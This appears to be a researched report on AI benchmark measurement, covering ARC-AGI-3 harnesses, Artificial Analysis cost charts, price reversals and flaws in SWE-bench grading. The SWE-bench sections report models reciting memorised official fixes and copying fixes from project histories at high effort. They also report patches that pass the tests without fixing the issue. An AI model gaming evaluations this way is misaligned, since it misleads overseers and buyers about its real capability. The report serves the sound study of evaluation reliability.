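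The choice of harness can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports ARC Prize's 4 December results for models from three companies. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2's higher score from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't label the harness. The score is presumably from the Provider Adapter, because Fable scored much lower under the Standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
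|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the Provider Adapter, the three models are within 2.5 points of each other, which is less than two games are worth. A buyer can conclude that all three can learn this kind of game, but can't tell much about which is best at it. The Standard harness separates them more clearly. Fable's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra could still be partly luck, but its 31-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon is too large for that.

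The Results page has a single ARC-AGI-3 column without the labels. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, the same mismatched comparison that appeared on OpenAI's launch page.

Other harnesses can supply the missing memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs an open-weight model and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition, running on one graphics card for nine hours. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so the score doesn't show how much the files alone contributed.

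ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving guards. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. To a lesser degree, the 99.9% score could also be considered a combined result.

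Neither condition tests ordinary work. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the benchmark "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". It called Astra's results a major milestone but declined to call the model artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

### o3's two scores on ARC-AGI-1

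ARC Prize had published two scores for one OpenAI model before. In December 2024 it tested o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), reported that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles within the public leaderboard's $10,000 compute limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

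The extra compute halved the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong, but each tenfold increase raised its score by only about five points. Even the lower score was far above the 5% that GPT-4o had scored earlier that year, and Chollet said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles.

ARC-AGI-1 is no longer useful for comparing the best models. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed ten entries with the same score, 98.5%, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

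Better reasoning probably accounts for much of that rise, but *ARC-AGI-3* argues that familiarity contributed too. A developer can have a model generate and solve huge numbers of similar puzzles, check the answers, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The private puzzles then closely resemble ones the model has practised on, even if nobody has leaked them.

The paper's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI puzzles represent colours as numbers, and in its reasoning the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC Prize's prompt hadn't named the benchmark or explained the colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, although it doesn't show how much this exposure raised its score.

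ARC Prize tried to prevent the same thing in ARC-AGI-3 by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. Leading models' scores still rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, with the help of the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

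## Cost-performance charts: the GPT-6 models on the Pareto frontier

Most buyers have to weigh a model's score against its price. Artificial Analysis publishes charts for this purpose, in which each point is one model at one effort level. The vertical axis shows the score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks in office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The horizontal axis shows the average cost per task, which Artificial Analysis calculates from the token counts that each company's API reports. The calculation includes the discount that companies give for cached input, which is text the model has recently processed.

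On 9 September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1*, Artificial Analysis placed all five effort levels of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Pareto frontier. Ten weeks later, it reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task.

### Finding the frontier

One point dominates another if it scores at least as high, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two. You can find the frontier by sorting the points from cheapest to most expensive and keeping only those that score higher than every cheaper point.

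The table applies this rule to six points from version 5 of the index, first without GPT-6.2 Sol and then with it. The costs of GPT-6.2 Sol and of Claude Fable 5.1 at max are estimates from ratios that Artificial Analysis published.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Before GPT-6.2 | After GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 57 | about $0.94 | – | Frontier |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 43 | $1.42 | Frontier | Dominated |
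| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 38 | $4.47 | Dominated | Dominated |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 | Frontier | Dominated |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 50 | $10.85 | Dominated | Dominated |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 49 | about $13 | Dominated | Dominated |

Before GPT-6.2, Astra at low effort is the cheapest point, so it is on the frontier. Fable at low effort costs three times as much and scores five points lower, so Astra dominates it. Astra at max costs more than both but scores higher, so it is also on the frontier. Fable's two higher settings cost more than Astra at max and score lower. Fable at max also scores one point below Fable at xhigh, but a difference that small could easily be noise.

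GPT-6.2 Sol then removes every other point in the table from the frontier. It also beats the three Astra settings missing from the table, because Artificial Analysis lists low as Astra's cheapest setting and none of Astra's five settings scores above 57. The only doubtful case is Astra at max, which has the same rounded score as GPT-6.2 Sol. If its unrounded score is slightly higher, Astra at max stays on the frontier at more than six times the price.

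The full chart has many more models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher, so GPT-6.2 Sol is one point on a longer frontier.

A similar oddity appeared in September, when Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at max effort. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63, so Astra seemed to dominate Fable. Artificial Analysis still listed Fable on the frontier, presumably because its score before rounding was a fraction of a point higher.

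### Three versions of the index

GPT-6 Astra's score at max effort rose from 53 in the September report to 57 by November because Artificial Analysis revised the index, not because the model improved. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the revised index, a gain of five points. Comparing that score with September's 53 would wrongly suggest a gain of nine.

The September figure was a revision of an earlier one. When Astra launched on 3 September, the index was at version 4.1.1, and an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* page listed Astra at 61 points and $1.67 per task. The table compares Astra with Fable 5.1, both at max effort, on the three versions of the index.

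| Index version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 (early September) | 61, $1.67 | 66, $3.76 | −5 |
| 4.3 (9 September) | 53, $3.26 | 53, $7.63 | 0 |
| 5 (in use by November) | 57, $6.24 | 49, about $13 | +8 |

Fable went from five points ahead of Astra to eight behind because the revisions changed the mix of work in the index. If they had only made the index harder, both scores would have fallen and the order would probably have held. Version 4.3 added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, run with a different harness, and replaced a banking customer-service test with AutomationBench-AA, which has models carry out business workflows in simulated apps. Artificial Analysis found that Astra led on both new tests. Version 5 then dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office tasks on which Astra had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

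Those changes favoured Astra, but there is no sign that Artificial Analysis made them for that reason. It said it had already planned the version 4.3 changes to make the index more realistic and include more private tasks that developers can't train on. The revisions still matter to anyone using the chart, because most of Astra's settings were behind GPT-5.6 Sol on cost on 3 September, and all of them were on the frontier six days later.

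Other revisions have had very little effect. In August, when Artificial Analysis changed the model that grades some answers, most scores moved by less than a point and the same models stayed on top.

The cost per task also depends on the index version. Astra's rose from $1.67 to $6.24 because the newer tasks take more work, while OpenAI's listed price stayed at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A buyer can compare two costs from the same version but can't use either to forecast the bill for a different job.

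### Tokens, time and coding

Measuring output tokens instead of cost changes which models look efficient. In September, Astra at max used 27,000 output tokens per task, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000 for the same score. Both models have the same list prices for input and output, so most of the difference in cost probably comes from the number of output tokens. Fable even had cheaper cached input, at $0.25 per million tokens against Astra's $1.00.

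When companies charge different prices per token, the cost and token charts can have different frontiers. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models on the cost frontier, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had models on the token frontier. At least one Meta model used more tokens than its rivals but was priced so low per token that it was still good value. Buyers have no reason to mind the extra tokens unless they make the model slow.

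Time is a separate measure. Artificial Analysis gives these figures for GPT-6 Astra on version 5 of the index:

| Effort | Score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| high | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

High effort dominates xhigh on both tokens and time, at least with rounded scores. Going from low to medium adds nine points and three and a half minutes, while going from high to max adds two points and 11 minutes.

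These times are less stable than the token counts, because Artificial Analysis divides the output token count by the speed of the company's servers. In another snapshot of the same model, the time at max is 22.2 minutes for the same 54.3 million tokens, because the speed was 39 tokens per second instead of 45. The calculation also leaves out the time that tools take, so a programmer whose test suite runs for ten minutes would wait longer than the chart shows with any model.

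Different models can stand out on the cost and time charts. In June, Artificial Analysis highlighted DeepSeek V4 Pro for cost, with 44 points at $0.04 per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for time, with 46 points in 1.6 minutes. Someone running a million tasks overnight would care about the cost chart, while someone waiting at a desk would care about the time chart.

Plotting only each model's top setting can hide better options. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every setting of Terra, the middle model of the three, some setting of Sol or Luna either scored higher at no extra cost or matched its score for less. A chart of only the top settings would still put Terra on the frontier if it scored above Luna and cost less than Sol, because the chart would leave out the Sol or Luna setting that was a better choice.

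The most relevant chart for programmers is the Coding Agent Index, which tests each model in a coding app, such as Codex or Claude Code. In September, the case for upgrading from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was stronger on this index than on the main one. Astra at max scored seven points more for about 15% more money, compared with six points more for about 60% more money on the main index. Astra also tied with Fable 5.1 at 62 points and cost about 40% less.

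In the GPT-6.2 release, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on the main index and none on the coding index. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the main index but lost three on the coding index, mainly because it left out key facts more often when answering questions about code. OpenAI cut Astra's listed prices by 20% and its price for cached input from $1.00 to $0.40. Several settings of both models are therefore on the coding frontier, but a programmer who reads only the main index score would expect better code and mostly get lower prices.

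### How these charts mislead

The cost axis on such charts is often logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. On the September index, moving from Astra at low effort ($0.82 per task) to Astra at max ($3.26) multiplies the cost by 4.0, and moving from there to Fable 5.1 at max ($7.63) multiplies it by 2.3. The second step is therefore about 60% as long as the first on a logarithmic axis, even though it is 1.8 times as large in dollars. Over 10,000 tasks, the first step adds $24,400, and the second adds $43,700 for almost no difference in score.

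Charts also join the points with a line, but a buyer can choose only the settings at the points, and there is none between low and medium. A buyer can split the work between two settings, but the result does not fall on the line if the cost axis is logarithmic. On version 5, sending half the tasks to Astra at low and half to Astra at max would average 50 points for $3.83 per task, while a straight line between the two points on a logarithmic axis would show 50 points at $2.98. Cost does not always rise with effort, and on ARC-AGI-3 Astra's highest setting was its cheapest.

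Charts usually show each score as a dot, without its uncertainty. The Intelligence Index includes some small benchmarks. Its 70 scientific tasks carry 15% of the weight, and its 40 physics problems carry another 10%. If a model solves about half the tasks on each benchmark, and we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar work, the eight benchmarks other than AA-Briefcase (a test of long office projects) would give the index a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two models would be up to 2.2 points.

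By that estimate, the five-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is probably real, while gaps of one or two points are weak evidence of a real difference. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) sensibly calls scores of 61 and 60 "effectively tied". But the frontier rule doesn't account for the margin of error, so a lead of a tenth of a point is enough to put a model on the frontier. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, handles this better by plotting a 95% interval around every score on its cost chart.

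The average cost per task can also be far from what a particular kind of work costs. In July, Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5 at $17.79 per task on AA-Briefcase. In early September, the model's average across the whole index was $2.34. A consulting firm that budgeted from the average would have set aside less than a seventh of what it needed. The average combines hard tasks with easy ones, on which higher effort mostly adds cost.

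A model on the frontier can still be a poor buy for a particular job. The frontier in September ran from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, with a score of 26, to Fable 5.1, with 53, and few buyers would consider both. In June, The Decoder compared Claude Fable 5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro on Artificial Analysis' index for strategy and operations work. Fable led by 12 points and cost $3.48 per task, more than 100 times DeepSeek's $0.03. If 12 points meant 12 more successes per 100 tasks, Fable would be worth the extra $3.45 per task whenever a success was worth more than about $29, as it would be for a market analysis but not for sorting email.

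### Adding the cost of checking and failure

The cost per task on a chart covers only the charge for using the model. Someone usually has to check the result, and a failed attempt has to be repeated.

Let r be the cost of a run, k the cost of checking it and p the chance that it succeeds. If the check catches every failure and each new attempt has the same chance of success, a task takes 1/p attempts on average. The expected cost of a success is therefore

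(r + k)/p.

GPT-6 Astra's version 5 costs are $1.42 at low effort and $6.24 at max. As a hypothetical example, it might succeed 60% of the time at low effort and 80% at max on a company's work.

| Cost of one check | Cost per success, low | Cost per success, max |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.37 | $7.80 |
| $5 | $10.70 | $14.05 |
| $10 | $19.03 | $20.30 |
| $20 | $35.70 | $32.80 |

When checks are free, as with automated tests, low effort costs less than a third as much as max effort. The two settings cost the same when a check costs about $13, which is 23 minutes of work at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. Above that, max effort is cheaper because the checker spends less time on failed results. The company's best choice depends more on how it checks results than on token prices.

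*The Price of Thinking* (2026) uses a simpler version of this measure, the total bill divided by the number of correct answers. This improves on cost per task because it spreads the cost of failed attempts over the correct answers. But it leaves out the cost of checking answers, so it will tend to favour cheap settings with a lower success rate.

The assumption about retries matters too. Suppose that at low effort the model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. If the company gives up after three attempts, it pays for an average of 1.8 attempts per task, or three per solved task instead of the 1.67 in the formula, and 40% of the tasks are still unsolved.

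If nobody checks the results, each failure costs whatever damage it causes rather than the price of repeating the task. With a loss of L per failure, a task costs on average $1.42 + 0.4L at low effort and $6.24 + 0.2L at max. Max is therefore the better choice once a failure costs more than about $24, as a wrong figure in a contract easily can.

### When the lower listed price costs more

Artificial Analysis has to run a model to find its cost per task, but many buyers rely on the listed price per token instead. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this leads them to the wrong model.

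In the first version of the study, from March, the researchers ran eight models, each set to use its full reasoning ability, on nine sets of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming. For every pair of models on every task set, they compared the listed prices (input plus output) with the actual bills. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more. The revised version, from May, has 12 task sets, including agentic work, and reports such reversals in 32% of comparisons.

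On one AIME problem, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found the right answer by the same method, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Gemini cost 2.5 times as much on that problem, even though its listed price was 78% lower. Across all nine task sets, Gemini cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527. When the researchers excluded reasoning tokens from the costs, the number of reversals fell by 70%.

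The largest reversal in the study was 28-fold, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of multiple-choice questions, but Haiku seems to have run without extended reasoning. The paper's example among models that all reasoned at length is a 6.2-fold reversal.

*The Price of Thinking* does not show that buyers who chose the model with the lower listed price got a bad deal. It notes that it used one reasoning setting per model and analysed cost separately from quality, so a model with a surprisingly high bill may also have given better answers, or might have been cheap at a lower setting. Even in the revised version, listed prices correctly identified the cheaper model in 68% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

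Listed prices predict costs much better in some work. The agents in *Science Prediction Universe* differed about sevenfold in how much text they read, and prices explained most of the range in their costs. GPT-6.1 Sol read slightly more than GPT-6 Astra at max effort, for a fifth of the price. Listed prices are a good guide when models use similar numbers of tokens, but a buyer can't know whether they do without running them.

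Among newer models, too, the one with the lower list price can cost more per task. In September, xAI's Grok 4.6 was listed at $2 for input and $6 for output, compared with $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, Grok's cheapest setting cost $0.48 per task, while Sol's cost $0.26.

The cost of running a model on the same query also varies from run to run. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly sent the same query to the same model, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. This variation largely averages out over hundreds of tasks. It matters more to a buyer who tries a model on two or three examples, or who has to quote a customer a fixed price for a single job.

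### Is the work getting cheaper?

An older Epoch AI analysis of six benchmarks over three years found that the price per million tokens for models reaching a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year. These declines would overstate the savings if newer models used more tokens to reach the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls about 13-fold a year.

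Zhu, however, finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling. Both findings can be true because they concern different prices. Epoch AI looks for the cheapest model that reaches a fixed level of performance. The price of the tasks people complete also depends on which models they choose and how much work they hand over.

Artificial Analysis' figures show both patterns within ten weeks. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 points for about 15% of the cost. Over the same period, the cost per task of Anthropic's best model at max effort roughly doubled, from about $13 for Fable 5.1 to $26.54 for the more capable Fable 5.2.

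An earlier model also cost more per task despite cheaper tokens. Fable 5.1 cost 20% more than Fable 5 because it used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Artificial Analysis estimates that it would have cost $5.16 per task instead of $3.76 without a 75% cut in the price of cached input.

The kind of work has also changed. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that an agentic coding task uses about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning question. If a company switched from such questions to agentic coding tasks while the price per token fell 40-fold, each request would cost nearly 90 times as much. The company might still save money, since a finished coding task is worth far more than an answer to a question.

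## SWE-bench: passing tests and being accepted by maintainers

A low cost per solved task helps a buyer only if the solutions are usable. On SWE-bench, long the standard measure of AI coding ability, a task counts as solved when the model's code passes a set of automated tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of three of the software projects behind SWE-bench whether they would accept code that passed these tests. METR concluded that they would reject roughly half of it.

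### How a software issue becomes a benchmark task

Open-source projects keep public lists of "issues", where users report bugs or ask for features. A programmer who fixes one submits the changed code, called a patch, in a pull request. A maintainer reviews the pull request and, if satisfied, merges it into the project. SWE-bench's tasks come from issues that programmers had already fixed in this way in 12 Python projects. For each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

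OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark is graded. The harness applies the model's patch and runs tests that the model never sees, all of which must pass. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and should keep passing, which catches patches that break something else.

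One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, which wrongly accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The human fix changed the last symbol of two search patterns. A suitable test would submit such a name and check that Django rejects it, while the older tests would check that ordinary names still work.

The tests usually come from the original pull request, whose author wrote them to check one particular fix, so they can reject other fixes that work just as well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a task in the original benchmark whose tests required an exact message that a model had no way to infer. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software developers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later estimated that 5% to 10% of these were still faulty.

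### What METR asked the maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects: two from scikit-learn (machine learning), one from Sphinx (documentation) and one from pytest (software testing). They reviewed 296 patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR used the 31 that had failed separately, to check whether the tests reject good work.

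The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, but a maintainer might have remembered an old patch or recognised a model's style.

For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, and gave the main reason. METR asked maintainers to apply their usual standards, with two exceptions. They could not run the project's usual automated checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. They also had to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any. This second exception favoured the models, since a real reviewer might send back a patch that had no tests.

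The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had once merged all of them. Many of the rejections probably reflect personal taste or standards that have changed since. On average, they rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so a lot of the disagreement was about minor changes.

METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

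### The gap between tests and maintainers

After this adjustment, the models' average score was 24.2 points higher from the tests than from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and wrote an acceptable patch on about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests.

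The maintainers therefore rejected about 61% of the patches that had passed, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR writes that "roughly half" would not be merged even after adjusting, which is slightly too high for the adjusted figure but a fair description of the two together.

The adjustment is based on 47 human patches, so the 68% rate has a standard error of about seven points, which METR's published margins don't include. The adjusted gap would still be about 16 points if the true rate were two standard errors lower, and about 30 points if it were two standard errors higher.

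Dividing by 68% could still be the wrong correction. If the maintainers recognised some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, the baseline is too high and the models' adjusted scores are too low. If they sometimes accepted bad patches, the models' scores are too high.

The gap also varied by project: it was 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the study can't show whether pytest has higher standards or METR happened to find a strict reviewer.

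### Why maintainers rejected working code

Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue properly or broke other parts of the project, even though they had passed the tests. The maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Code quality may not matter to someone who needs a quick repair to a private script, but a maintainer will have to read and change the code for years.

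The maintainers' complaints went beyond finishing touches. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Under this lower standard, about 85% of the human patches succeeded, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than the Anthropic models by this measure, despite similar test results.

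METR found weak evidence that the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainer scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend in scikit-learn was the opposite.

METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and all the patches came from one harness. METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. It thinks the gap makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced developers down in its earlier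 study.

### Tests that reject correct code

When METR's maintainers checked patches that had failed the tests, they would have accepted a patch for only one of the 27 issues. OpenAI found a much bigger problem among the hardest tasks. An audit it published in February 2026 examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

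In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One task asked for type information to be added to the diagrams made by pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The official fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name but the task description never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests have checked anything.

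Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. In one task from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request fixed three issues with one function. The task describes only one of them, a missing root when a number divides evenly, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% comes from tasks that OpenAI chose because a good model kept failing them. Faulty tests can cause such failures, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. That is well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%, and METR's 27 issues are too few to rule out 16%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

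### Remembered answers

OpenAI's audit also found signs of contamination. SWE-bench tasks and their official fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. To test what models could recall about each task, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns.

All three models had memorized at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to the search patterns in the Django username task when given only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to an astronomy library and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced another Django fix from a fragment of the issue.

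GPT-5 could see the official fixes while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed answers. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. OpenAI published selected examples but not the share of tasks that each model remembered, so the audit can't show how much contamination raised any model's score. OpenAI also had some interest in discrediting a benchmark on which Anthropic's models had usually led, though its evidence counts against its own model too.

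Memorizing a task can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

Prathifkumar (2025) describes an earlier test by Liang and colleagues, who gave models only the text of each issue and asked which file contained the bug. OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than a recited patch, because issues often mention the part of the program that failed, and a model can have learned how Django is organised without memorising the fix.

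Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the idea that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. He points out that models score close to zero when these benchmarks first appear, which they would not do if they had memorised the answers (Press, 2026). This is a good argument about the models of that time, but it is less convincing for models trained after the benchmark became famous. Even those models benefit from remembering a function name only if they can already write the rest of the patch.

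Anthropic addressed contamination when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. A model that failed all 82 of the tasks OpenAI found flawed could score at most 84%, so Mythos must have solved around 50 of them. It may have remembered details or guessed them from the conventions in the surrounding code.

To estimate the effect of memory, Anthropic had a Claude model rate how likely each patch was to have come from memorisation. The model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then rescored every model without the suspicious tasks, using stricter and looser cut-offs. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the analysis, reports that Mythos kept a substantial lead at every cut-off. This is good evidence that copying did not produce the lead, but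 a patch that uses a remembered name like `edit_only` in otherwise original code could easily go undetected.

### SWE-Bench Pro and OpenAI's second audit

In February OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced that benchmark, which has longer and harder tasks. The best model initially scored 23.3%. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but less than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

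*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on LessWrong the day after OpenAI's announcement, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks. In many of them, the tests barely checked the feature the model had to build. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation but no email address, but both tests supplied one. In another task, the tests expected the operator "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", so a model that implemented the operator correctly would fail.

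OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July, after the top score on the 731 public tasks had risen to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately. A researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

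In one of these tasks, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The two audits differ on which flaw is most common. The LessWrong post most often found tests that were too lenient, but OpenAI's engineers named this as the main problem in only 9.4% of all tasks, and its agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to expose strict tests than lenient ones, so it may have missed tasks that models pass too easily.

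Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate existing scores without the broken tasks and see whether the models' ranking changes.

### Errors in both directions

Strict tests make models look worse than they are, while lenient tests and remembered answers make them look better. Datacurve tried to measure both kinds of grading error on SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat, the company ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong, though the judge may have made mistakes. Datacurve sells its expertise in this area and was promoting a rival benchmark, DeepSWE,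 for which it reported error rates of about 1% or less.

If these rates are right and a model truly solves a share q of the tasks, its expected score is

0.76q + 0.085(1 − q) = 0.085 + 0.675q.

A model that truly solves 60% of tasks would score 49%, and one that solves 10% would score 15%. The two errors cancel out at about 26%, so the benchmark overrates models below that level and underrates models above it. It also shrinks a true ten-point difference between two models to less than seven points.

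By this formula, a perfect model would score only 76%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Datacurve's sample was small, so its 24% could be too high. The top models could also have benefited from contamination or from copying official fixes from project histories, which Sun and colleagues observed at high effort.

### Do the rankings survive?

In the formula above, a higher q always gives a higher score, so errors that affect every model equally would not change the ranking. But suppose two models both truly solve 60% of tasks, and one has memorized enough function names that strict tests reject only 10% of its correct patches. That model would score 57% and the other 49%.

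Model rankings have changed with the choice of benchmark. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied fixes on Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, GPT-5.5 in Codex then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and that its graders check what the program does rather than how the code is written. Because the two benchmarks differ in both tasks and grading, the new order doesn't by itself prove that the old one was wrong.

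METR's study offers a cleaner comparison because the tests and the maintainers judged the same patches. The table shows each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that METR estimates the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
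| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by either standard, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. METR warns that the horizons are rough because most of the tasks take people similar amounts of time. GPT-5's low rank is still consistent with the maintainers' complaints about its code. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had nearly identical test results, so a buyer who chose between them on that basis would have missed this difference.

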